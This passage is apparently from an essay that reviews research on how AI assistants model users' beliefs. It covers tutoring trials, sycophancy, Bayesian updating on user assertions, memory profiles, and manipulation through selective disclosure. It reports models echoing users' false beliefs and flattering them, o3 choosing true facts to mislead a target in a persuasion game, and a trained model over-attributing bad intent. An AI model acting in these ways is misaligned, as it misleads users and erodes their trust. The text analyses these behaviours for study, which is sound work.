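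Students may also ignore a tutor that withholds answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises a two-year randomised trial, in 18 middle schools, of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. The median student used Khanmigo in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, and the gains on standardised tests were small.

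The rules around a tutor can affect how well it works. In a field experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) varied whether students had AI help and whether they had to master one exercise before starting the next. Students with AI help attempted fewer questions but answered a larger share of them correctly. On a test a week later, students who had both AI help and the mastery requirement showed the most encouraging gains, although even these were only marginally significant.

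### Asking, explaining and refuting

Asher and colleagues tested a tutor that intervened after every error, whereas Khanmigo helped only when students asked. They recruited 400 American adults who could not write an equation for a fence around three sides of a rectangle, and gave them three similar practice problems. In one, 500 feet of fencing encloses a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate in one of the sides of length x, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

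After each attempt, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also read a standard explanation. A third group read the standard explanation and, after an error, two or three sentences that Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote about it. The fourth group talked to the same model, which asked guiding questions and withheld the answer for up to six replies.

The questions led participants to a correct equation after 64% of their errors. On harder versions of the practice problems, the group that received questions scored nine percentage points higher than the two groups that read explanations, an effect size of 0.24. It had no advantage on problems that went beyond what participants had practised. The explanations about specific errors were no better than the standard ones, and neither kind was reliably better than showing the correct equation. Participants still rated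 feedback with explanations or questions as more helpful than the equation alone.

The case for asking questions is still fairly weak. The result only just reached statistical significance, and participants took the test immediately after practising. The group that answered questions also spent 13 minutes on the session, while the others spent about seven. Six more minutes of practice problems might have helped just as much.

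In one of the conversations, a participant entered x + 2y = 500 for the yard with the gate. From the equation alone, a tutor could only guess why an x was missing. Gemini asked for the perimeter without a gate, and the participant answered correctly, so the problem was not the formula for a rectangle. Gemini then asked about the gate, and the participant explained that they had removed that whole side. Those two questions revealed the false belief, and a third, about whether the gate took up the entire side, led the participant to correct the equation.

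A tutor could have refuted the belief directly by saying that a gate removes only its own width from the fence. The experiment's explanations of specific errors mostly described the equation, for example as missing a term, rather than addressing the belief behind it, so the experiment was not a good test of refutation. These explanations also came with a standard one, which may have made them redundant. Like the LearnLM trial, the experiment therefore doesn't show whether naming a misconception works better than explaining the subject clearly.

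Refutation is also risky if the assistant is mistaken. In *GenAI and misinformation in education*, Fulsher, Pagkratidou and Kendeou (2025) point out that generative AI can both correct and create misinformation. If an assistant is unsure what the user believes or what is true, it makes sense to ask the user or check the facts before correcting them.

### Do language models adapt to the learner?

These responses are adaptive only if they change with the learner. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested this on 75 short episodes from sessions in which children solved equations with a tutoring system while a parent helped. Three language models suggested messages that the parent could send. The full prompt included five elements: the child's correct steps, the child's incorrect steps, the system's hints, its suggested next step and the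 skills involved. Borchers and Shou ran the full prompt and then removed each element in turn, which gave 1,350 responses in total.

Borchers and Shou converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how much the responses changed when an element was missing. The change was significant for only one of the 15 combinations of model and element, when Llama3-70B was not given the incorrect steps. GPT-4o's responses did not change significantly whichever element was missing. Hooshyar and colleagues interpret this as evidence that language models respond mostly to surface text and not to deeper information about the learner.

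Even the one positive result could be due to chance. If no removal had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$$

The test could also have missed real adaptation. To count as significant, a change had to be large compared with the differences between responses drawn at random, including responses to different episodes. A model might mention the child's error only when it knew about it, but still write two similar messages about the same equation. The elements also overlapped. For example, a hint to divide both sides by 2 and a suggested next step of dividing by 2 contain much the same information, so removing one might make little difference.

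Newer models do respond to information about the learner. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) had GPT-5.2 choose teaching strategies for simulated learners, with and without a description of the learner's situation. For every learner, the description brought its choices closer to human experts' choices. GPT-5.2 still relied mostly on strategies for teaching procedures, while the experts also considered motivation and circumstances.

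*ExplainRoute* (Gai, Zhang and Huang, 2026) measured the benefit of seeing a learner's words separately from the benefit of classifying the learner. The study used 443 learners' explanations of lines of Java code and a tutor based on a Qwen3 model. Another language model rated the tutor's responses 2.82 out of 5 on average when the tutor asked an open question without seeing the explanation, and 4.60 when it could see the explanation. Three teaching assistants who rated a smaller sample also preferred responses from tutors that could see the explanation.

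Adding an explicit diagnosis did not help further. In another version, a second model classified the explanation as incorrect, partial, adequate or uncertain, and the tutor then chose between an open question and a more pointed one. These responses scored 4.52, slightly below those of tutors that always asked the same kind of question. The teaching assistants found no reliable difference.

Gai and colleagues scored explanations by how closely they matched an expert's. Of the 265 explanations this rule counted as incorrect, the language model labeled only 26 as incorrect. But a short explanation can be true without matching the expert's. One learner wrote that a line set a maximum to the first value in a list. This was true, and the model classified it as adequate, but the scoring rule counted it as incorrect. The study therefore gives better evidence that tutors should read what learners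 write than that language models can't judge it.

Few studies examine both how a learner model changes teaching and whether that affects learning. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analysed 88 studies of language-model tutors. Twenty explicitly modelled the learner's state, and 14 of those used the model to choose what the tutor did next. Only nine combined such a model with an explicit teaching policy and measured outcomes for the learner or the task. One promising result comes from using learner models to choose exercises, the use that already had the best support. In a classroom experiment described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, students whose software adjusted the difficulty of problems to their performance scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on exams than students who followed a standard sequence.

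### Warmth and correction

Responding to a user's beliefs and feelings can make an assistant less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the AI's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

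The warm models made 7.4 percentage points more errors than the originals on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Only about four of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to echo the user, since the warm models were already less accurate when users stated no belief.

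Training a model on conversations rewritten in a different style doesn't have to make it less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the retrained models did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm also raised error rates, though less consistently than training did.

This doesn't mean assistants should be cold. A harsh correction can make people stop reading before they learn that they were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues measured whether the models' answers were correct, not whether people accepted them. Asher and colleagues note that students who use educational software often abandon an assignment after a mistake. In their experiment, participants who had to work through their errors found the session less frustrating than those who read explanations, although it took nearly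 twice as long. Among those who worked through their errors, the participants who corrected more of them also reported less frustration, perhaps because fixing an error feels better than being told about it.

To correct a user supportively, an assistant must decide what is true before it decides how to phrase the correction. GPT Tutor's instructions to GPT-4 included the correct solution, along with directions to encourage students and explain why a wrong step was wrong. An assistant without an answer key must first work out what is true.

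The correction also has to be clear enough for the user to notice. In the conversation about the gate, Gemini responded to the wrong equation with "You're off to a great start". This did little harm, because the tutor kept asking questions until the participant found the error. But someone using an assistant may take the same words as confirmation and leave after one reply. Borchers and Shou's measure of teaching quality favoured indirect corrections, which suit a pupil who has time to find the mistake. The measure would be a poor standard for judging replies to someone who is about to take the wrong dose of a medicine.

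A supportive reply about the missing package could say that the user is right that Python can't find it, but that it is installed in a different environment and reinstalling it won't fix the error. The reply could then show how to switch environments. The assistant can use warmer wording for a user who has spent all evening on the problem, as long as the reply still says that the package is installed.

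## Does modelling a user's beliefs reduce echoing?

Modelling a user's beliefs might reduce echoing because the assistant can compare the user's view with its own estimate, notice a mismatch and correct the user. A fraction tutor hardly needs this protection against echoing, since nothing a pupil enters can change its domain model. An assistant has to revise its estimates in response to users, but only as far as their evidence justifies.

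### What a user's opinion is worth

Let $p$ be the claim that a package isn't installed anywhere on the user's computer. The assistant saw the package in another environment earlier in the conversation, so it gives $p$ a credence (a probability) of only 0.1. The user then asserts $p$. Suppose users assert such things twice as often when they are true as when they are false. Bayes' rule then doubles the odds:

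$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 2 = \frac{2}{9}$$

Odds of 2 to 9 correspond to a credence of 2/11, or about 0.18. The assistant should take the claim a little more seriously than before but still think it is probably false.

The user's confidence would affect this calculation only if confident users were right more often than hesitant ones, which would change the factor of two. Repeating the assertion adds no new evidence, but an assistant that counted it three times would raise its credence to 0.47. If a full listing of every environment on the machine didn't include the package, and that result were 50 times as likely when $p$ is true as when it is false, the credence should rise from 0.1 to 0.85.

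Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, also use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging whether an update is warranted. They don't assume that language models follow it, and they note that in real conversations, usually nobody knows the probabilities the rule requires.

An assistant can fall short of this standard in two ways. The user's belief may raise the assistant's own estimate from 0.18 to, say, 0.6, so that the assistant sincerely reports a bad estimate. Or the estimate may stay at 0.18 while the assistant agrees with the user anyway. The user reads the same reply in both cases, but the remedies differ. A separate record of the assistant's estimate can expose the second failure, because the reply won't match the record, but not the first, because the record itself is wrong.

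### Inferring the belief before solving the problem

The best evidence for user-belief models comes from BASIS, the benchmark that opens with the missing package example. Ruan and colleagues wrote 390 scenarios about software, education, culture and personal preferences. In each one, the user has seen part of the situation, drawn a false conclusion and made a request that won't solve the problem. In one condition, a model received the request and what the user had seen, and simply tried to help. In the other, it first had to infer the user's belief and background, then use them in its solution. Another language model scored the solutions out of 100 against a checklist for each scenario. The table gives each model's average over the four subjects.

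| Model | Solution only | Belief and background first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 1.9 |

Extra reasoning doesn't explain the gains. When Ruan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to think step by step without mentioning the user's beliefs, it scored 26.0, barely above its original score. The content of the inferred belief matters. When they gave models the belief and background of a user from a different scenario, every model's average score fell.

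However, the user is mistaken in every BASIS scenario, so an assistant that assumed all users were wrong would do well. Real users are right more often. Ruan and colleagues also had software experts read 100 long conversations between programmers and coding assistants. The experts judged that 53 of the programmers' instructions were correct and complete, 24 only left something out, and 23 contained a substantial error. BASIS can't measure how often an assistant that looks for false beliefs would wrongly correct instructions like those 53.

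The scoring may also favour the belief-first condition. The checklist guidelines called for an explicit refutation of any misconception, so a reply that discussed the user's belief could earn more points than one that fixed the problem equally well without discussing it. Evidence mattered more than the instruction to infer beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 37.5 to 68.4 when it could also read ten turns of the user's failed attempts, but those turns contained more information about the actual problem as well as the user's belief.

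In one of the software cases, describing the user's belief did not stop a model from adopting it. A developer's website connects to its database, but a command-line tool that opens the same database fails with a certificate error because the certificate settings never reach it. The developer thinks the tool is looking for the certificate files in the wrong folder, and asks for the file paths to be rewritten. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, described this belief correctly, then gave it as its own diagnosis. It supported the diagnosis by asserting that the tool ran from a different folder, which nothing in the problem established.

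Ruan and colleagues then trained this model with rewards for inferring beliefs and backgrounds correctly and for solving the problem. The trained version described the developer's belief in much the same way but found the missing settings. They chose these two replies from several runs because the contrast was clear, so the case shows that such leaks occur but not how common they are. Across the benchmark, the training raised solution scores by about 4 points when the model was given no earlier turns and 9.5 points when it was given ten. The largest reward was for solving the problem, so the model may have improved mainly by learning to solve such problems.

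### Assumptions about what the user wants

An assistant also makes assumptions about what its users want, which can lead it to fit its replies to the user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied such assumptions in connection with "social sycophancy", the excessive affirmation of a person's actions, feelings or self-image. In a typical case, someone describes a quarrel and asks whether they were in the wrong. When the researchers asked models to describe the people asking such questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers.

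They also had models rate each user from 0 to 1 on nine scales, such as how much the user wanted emotional support or information, and how likely the user was to be right. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas, to predict these ratings from the activations of two Llama models. Each probe gave them a direction, and they shifted the model's activations along it while the model wrote its reply.

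Weakening the assumption that users wanted support or approval made the replies less emotionally validating and more direct. It lowered an automatic measure of reply quality by at most about 10% within the main range tested, whereas steering directly against sycophancy lowered the same measure by more than half in the worst case.

These results are less relevant to false beliefs than they first appear. The validation score counts sentences such as "I'm sorry you're going through this", which endorse no belief. Cheng and colleagues' closest measure to echoing is "framing", which records whether a reply accepts the premise of the user's question. Steering toward the assumption that users wanted information or practical help reduced this acceptance reliably but only slightly. On factual questions and questions with false premises about cancer, steering had weak and inconsistent effects. Cheng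 and colleagues suggest that changing an assumption about the user can't supply medical knowledge that the model lacks.

One study traces the problem partly to a wrong model of what people want from AI. Crowdworkers read questions from people asking whether they had behaved badly. One group judged what the asker wanted from other people, and chose reassurance or emotional support over information 68% of the time. Another group imagined putting the question to an AI system, and chose support 54% of the time. For questions phrased to invite reassurance, the figures were 94% and 58%. Part of this gap may come from the wording, since the first group judged what somebody else wanted and the second imagined asking for themselves. The second group still chose support more than half the time, so an assistant that always assumed people wanted a neutral assessment would misjudge many of them.

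Just asking a model to state its assumptions didn't help. Replies written after the model had rated the user were at least as sycophantic as ordinary replies. This seems to conflict with BASIS, but the two studies asked the model for different things. Ruan and colleagues asked for the belief behind a request and told the model to use it to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked what the user was looking for, and a model that has just written "this user wants reassurance" may be more likely to provide it.

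Stored assumptions may also reinforce themselves. Cheng and colleagues applied their method to eight very long chatbot conversations in which people had developed delusions. GPT-4o and Gemini rated how much the users wanted support and companionship, and their ratings rose as the conversations went on. In simulated conversations with a suggestible user, such ratings rose faster if the model could see its own earlier ratings. Those earlier ratings were not new evidence about the user, so raising later ratings because of them resembles the mistake of counting one assertion three times.

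A model can assume that someone wants approval without giving them a flattering reply. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles, reports and forum posts about how people use AI. One set of documents described most users as trying to exploit others. The copy trained on that set was more likely than the other copies to assume that people asking for advice wanted validation rather than an objective view, yet its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures that Cheng and colleagues used.

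This assistant was the least sycophantic of the models compared, but measuring only sycophancy would have missed its serious faults. It attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. It judged ambiguous requests the same way whether the user's earlier requests had looked helpful or exploitative. It was also more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests.

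### Memory profiles and invented personas

Commercial assistants more often store general information about a person than a list of specific beliefs. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how such information affects sycophancy. Thirty-eight American college students each sent a chatbot an average of 90 queries over two weeks. The researchers then gave five models either a student's full conversation history or a memory profile condensed from it, and asked them for advice on ten everyday conflicts.

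The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in every case the forum had decided they did. Jain and colleagues counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without any context, then the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
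|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For three of the models, the profile increased sycophantic replies much more than the conversations it came from. The profile can't have contained more information about the student than they did, so something else must have caused the extra increase. Jain and colleagues suspect the accompanying instruction to personalise the reply. Unrelated conversations of the same length also raised the share of sycophantic replies, by 15 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the student.

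By the standard of the credence example, the profiles should have changed almost nothing. Knowing that a student studies biology and worries about deadlines is hardly evidence about whether they treated a friend badly on a trip, so it should multiply the odds by a factor close to one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, met this standard fairly well, so having a memory doesn't make the effect unavoidable. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

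Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, would mirror students' political views. They asked each model to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, with and without the student's conversation history. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the history made no significant difference, but the match improved where the model had inferred the student's politics correctly. When the model's inferences were very accurate, ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini than when it had inferred nothing.

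The models that understood the students' views best also reflected them most, which is a problem for the idea that more accurate user models will reduce echoing. The result may be less serious than it looks, because the task had dozens of acceptable answers and choosing a policy that the student likes isn't an error. But a student who wanted to learn what governments can do about immigration would have seen a narrower range of ideas without knowing it. The researchers tested this only with conversation histories, so the effect of memory profiles on political explanations is unknown.

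The effect of personal information also depends on the kind of conversation. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of a user's age, education, personality and other traits. When users asked for personal advice, the descriptions made replies more emotionally validating and more hedged, but the models also more often challenged how users had framed their problems. When asked who was to blame in a conflict, the models became more validating without changing how much responsibility they assigned. In debates, they became more open to the user's side. On factual questions, the descriptions had no systematic effect.

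Kelley and Riedl suggest that models reproduce different habits from their training data, in which advisers use what they know about a client to diagnose the problem, while friends in an argument use what they know about each other to keep the peace. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

In a further experiment, one model defended a position against another for ten rounds. It gave up that position more often when its opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experiences than when they were generic. The sampled traits were unrelated to whether the user was right, so they gave the models no good reason to change their view, although some of the concessions could be reasonable because a first-hand account can be evidence. An assistant that passes a test based on requests for advice could still concede too easily in an argument.

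### When less deference means less learning

Whether a separate record can help with factual echoing depends on where the echoing happens. Shapira and colleagues tested four models from 2026 on multiple-choice questions that the model could answer correctly, adding a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models often switched to that answer, but not only to please users. They followed experts, reference works and search tools more often than users, and users more often than an unspecified third party. They also followed a source more often when the prompt attributed higher accuracy to it. If the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that switched usually sided with the source.

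The researchers then told the models either that the user would read their answer and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. If the models had computed the right answer but withheld it to please the user, they should have been more accurate when only the grader would see it. Their accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the user's belief had influenced the estimates themselves.

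The test isn't conclusive. Both versions included a statement that only factual correctness would count toward the model's score, which may have discouraged flattery in both. A model that learned to agree with users in training could also keep doing so when the user isn't watching. Still, if most factual echoing occurs because the user's belief leaks into the assistant's own estimate, the assistant gains little from recording that belief unless it also protects its estimate.

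Protecting the estimate too strongly causes a different problem. Shapira and colleagues compared how often models accepted a suggestion from a user and from a credible source. This time, for half of the questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a credible source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
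| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 is far less sycophantic when judged on the first column alone, but it also ignored most suggestions from good sources and distinguished less than Sonnet 5 between weak and strong support. Instructions not to be sycophantic had a similar effect. They mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to accept corrections from credible sources. This reduction was closely correlated with the reduction in sycophancy.

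In the package example, an assistant that never updates makes only a small error after the user's assertion, because its estimate stays at 0.1 when it should rise to 0.18. But if its estimate is still near 0.1 after the user has pasted in a full listing, when it should be 0.85, the assistant will keep sending the user to an environment that doesn't contain the package.

Deferring to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights in a model. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users. Setting these weights to zero reduced the deference and left general abilities almost intact, but it also made the models less likely to correct a wrong answer when a reliable source pointed out the right one. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of reliable sources,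 about a third of the weights they found were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with new examples. Because the overlap is only partial, it may be possible to train a model to defer less to users without making it less responsive to reliable sources, but nobody has yet shown how.

Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that social sycophancy depends on the same weights. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results, in which steering changed social replies much more than factual ones. A developer who fixes one kind of echoing shouldn't expect the other to lessen.

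### Rewriting the claim as a question

One way to keep an assistant from echoing a user's opinion is to remove the opinion before the assistant answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tried this with three models. They wrote 40 yes/no questions without clear answers, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into a set of matching claims. Some were plain statements, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced".

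Two language models graded the replies for excessive agreement, flattery and similar behaviour. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to claims showed much more, and the scores rose with the certainty the user expressed. On debatable issues like these, a user's conviction is poor evidence that the claim is true, so the increase is hard to justify as updating on evidence.

The researchers then compared several ways of handling the claims. The table gives their sycophancy estimates on their statistical model's scale. Lower is better, and only the differences between estimates are meaningful.

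| How the model handled the claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Answered it directly | 1.13 |
| Answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrote it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that another model had written from it | −0.55 |

The last method did best, probably because the answering model never received the user's opinion, so it could neither adopt that opinion nor tailor its reply to it.

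In another experiment, Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, which is close to what a user-belief model does when it records a claim as somebody's opinion. Sycophancy fell only from 1.42 to 1.19, whereas an instruction not to be sycophantic reduced it to 0.73. Labelling an opinion as the user's is evidently not enough to prevent sycophancy. But the models weren't told to form their own estimate and compare it with the user's, so the experiment tested only half of the argument for keeping separate records of the two.

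Rewriting also has an advantage in the grading. A reply to a question has no stated opinion to agree with, so graders may find less agreement in it even if it is just as one-sided. The graders checked the replies for signs of sycophancy but not for accuracy, which would have been difficult to judge on such debatable questions.

The method also discards evidence. If a user's assertion only doubles the odds that a claim is true, the assistant loses little by ignoring it and staying at a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.18. But suppose the user administers the computer and makes such assertions 20 times as often when they are true as when they are false. The probability should then be 0.69, but an assistant that sees only the question will stay at 0.1. A better rewrite would remove the user's conclusion and keep their observations. "The package is missing, so reinstall it" could become "Why does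 this program stop with this error, given this list of packages?"

### Which user models help

A record of a specific belief is most useful when a request depends on the belief and the assistant can check it, as with the missing package and most of the BASIS scenarios. The assistant can use the record to decide what to check. Without checking, it may repeat the user's mistaken diagnosis as its own, as Qwen3-8B did with the certificate files.

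For factual opinions, the order of the steps probably matters more than the record of the user's belief. The assistant could first answer a neutral version of the question, which gives it the 0.1. It could then consider what the user is in a position to know, and raise the estimate to 0.18 for a guess or 0.69 for an administrator's report. It would then use the record only to decide which misunderstanding to address and how to explain it. Comparing the finished reply with the estimate would catch any change made to suit the user. Each step has some support from these experiments or from Bayes' rule, but none of the experiments tested the whole procedure. The procedure would also need several model calls per answer, which is hard to justify for casual questions.

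Reducing social echoing requires a different kind of user model. When someone asks whether they were wrong, the assistant needs to know whether they want comfort or a verdict, and a list of their factual beliefs is of little help. Steering the assistant's assumption about what the person wants made replies more direct with little downside, but having the assistant state that assumption sometimes made them worse. If the assistant can't tell what the person wants, it can ask, or offer sympathy and still say who was at fault.

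The case for using general profiles of a person's traits and history is the weakest. These profiles can make an explanation easier to follow, but they rarely contain evidence about whether the person is right, and they made unwarranted agreement much more common in three of the five models that Jain and colleagues tested. An assistant could ignore the profile when judging a claim or a conflict, then use it to choose examples and vocabulary. Inferred political views need even more care, because mirroring increased as the model inferred those views more accurately. If a user asks for an overview of immigration policy, the assistant has no good reason to use its guess about how they vote.

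## Does modelling a user's beliefs enable manipulation?

Teaching and manipulation both involve choosing what to tell people based on what they already believe. When a fraction tutor detects that a pupil adds denominators, it can point out that the pupil's answer to 4/9 + 1/9, 5/18, is smaller than 4/9, and leave out other true facts about fractions. The assistant whose operator sells cloud hosting also selects facts when it describes only cases where local installations fail. A model of the user's beliefs would help with either, so the difference must lie in how the assistant uses it.

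*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, as opposed to offering facts and reasons the person can examine. To judge whether a selection of facts is manipulative, it helps to ask whose goal the selection serves, whether it leaves the person with a false impression, and whether it would still work if the person knew why those facts were chosen.

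A tutor may withhold an answer to help the student learn, as Gemini did for up to six replies in Asher and colleagues' experiment. This creates no false belief, since the student knows that there is an answer and that the tutor isn't giving it. The method would work just as well if the tutor explained that people often learn more by working an answer out. If the tutor's owner earned money for every minute of use, and the tutor withheld the answer to prolong the session, the messages and the learner model could be the same. But the student would wrongly believe that the delay was for their benefit, and would probably leave on learning the real reason.

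The three questions don't always give the same answer. A salesperson who argues openly for a product serves their own goal without manipulating anyone. A teacher who tells young children that 6 can't be taken from 2 means to help them but gives them a false belief, which they will have to unlearn when they reach negative numbers. The instruction for LearnLM to hide that it was a bot also had an educational purpose, but it depended on students not knowing about it. A self-serving goal gives an assistant a motive to manipulate, but the other two questions are a better test of whether it is doing so.

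### A game of selective disclosure

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persuader can use a model of someone's knowledge and values to select facts that mislead them. In their game, a "target" chooses among three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal may increase, decrease or not affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and initially prefers proposal C.

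Suppose the target likes all three things and counts each increase as one point and each decrease as minus one. The table gives one set of totals that fits Moore and colleagues' example.

| Proposal | Total at first | After two chosen facts | After all four missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two chosen facts are that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. The persuader must not mention that B speeds up development and increases trust, because a fully informed target would choose B. The persuader would also fail by revealing nothing.

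Random disclosure rarely works either. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two would spoil the plan and five make no difference. If a persuader picks a fact at random $n$ times, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

$$P = \frac{7^n - 2 \times 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

Of the $9^n$ possible sequences of picks, $7^n$ avoid both facts that would spoil the plan. The formula subtracts from these the $6^n$ sequences that also leave out the first necessary fact and the $6^n$ that also leave out the second. It then adds back the $5^n$ that leave out both, because it has subtracted them twice. As a share of all sequences, the result is highest at six picks, at about 7.5%.

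In the first experiment, the target was a simple bot that always chose the proposal with the highest total, given the facts it had. It answered questions about its knowledge and values truthfully but volunteered nothing. In half of the games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to ask. The second experiment replaced the bot with people. Moore and colleagues assigned them values and paid them for choosing well by those values. In the third, people used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The persuader was either a person or o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025. The table shows how often each succeeded.

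| Target | o3, target's views hidden | o3, views shown | People, views hidden | People, views shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

The human results against the bot come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In that study, the older model o1-preview also did no better than chance when the bot's views were hidden, but succeeded 78% of the time when they were visible.

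o3 failed against the bot mainly because it disclosed too many facts and asked too few questions. When the bot's views were hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions per game about what the bot knew or wanted and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. In one conversation, o3 also told the bot that the effect on safety was about ten units and the other effects about three, which the bot ignored. The game specifies only whether each effect is an increase or a decrease.

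These results support the worry that modelling a user's beliefs enables manipulation. With access to the bot's knowledge and values, o3 raised its success rate by 59 percentage points and became much better than people at choosing a misleading set of true facts. An assistant with an accurate memory profile starts a conversation in much the same position, because it already has a record of the user's views and doesn't need to be good at drawing them out.

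Withholding a user model from an assistant doesn't stop it from persuading people, which limits the worry about modelling users' beliefs. In the second experiment, o3 persuaded people about half the time without seeing their views, and it rarely asked about them, averaging 0.4 questions per game. People often volunteered what they wanted to know, and Moore and colleagues suggest that people also responded to arguments that would not have affected the bot. When the researchers replayed o3's disclosures from these games to the bot, it would have chosen o3's proposal only 2% of the time.

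The increase from 51% to 66% when o3 could see people's views was not statistically significant, but these figures come from only 43 and 35 games. A rough calculation suggests the true difference could be anywhere from a 7-point decrease to a 37-point increase. The experiment shows that o3 could persuade people without a user model, but not whether having one would have helped considerably.

Persuasion in this game also doesn't always hurt the target. In the example above, a target who switches from C to A misses the best proposal, B, but still gains a point. Moore and colleagues found that people chose the proposal the bot would have chosen with the same information in 61% of games, an equally good one in 20%, a better one in 19% and practically never a worse one. Part of o3's success came from ties, in which the bot always kept its first choice but people were willing to switch.

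In the third experiment, o3 won 17 of 18 games (94%) when it could see people's survey answers, which seems to bring back the worry about manipulation. However, Moore and colleagues had excluded 65 other games in this condition because the target's first choice didn't match the values that the survey suggested. When they relaxed this rule, seeing the answers no longer made a significant difference to o3's success, although o3 still did significantly better than human persuaders who saw such answers. People's values could also change in this experiment. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which is an attempt to change what someone wants rather than what they know.

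A model of the user's beliefs probably helps a persuader most when the target, like the bot, weighs facts carefully but trusts the persuader's selection of them. A confident tone won't sway such a person, so the persuader has to find facts that will persuade them and omit those that would dissuade them. Many conscientious users of assistants may be like this, because they check whether each statement is true but can't easily check what the assistant left out.

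### Newer models

o3 is now well behind the best models. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six models, including GPT-5, on a related skill. The models had to give characters in a simulated building certain beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't, for example, a model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it.

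GPT-5 completed about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. But the characters only watched, so a model could always work out their beliefs from what it had let them see. This resembles the games in which o3 could see its target's views, and o3 was already good at those games. Slater and colleagues' tasks don't measure the harder skill of finding out what a reticent person thinks and then using it.

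All of the models, like the people, did better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment. The difference may only reflect the difficulty of the tasks, because creating a false belief requires hiding something as well as showing something. A more capable model could become equally good at both without becoming less honest.

### How much does personal information add?

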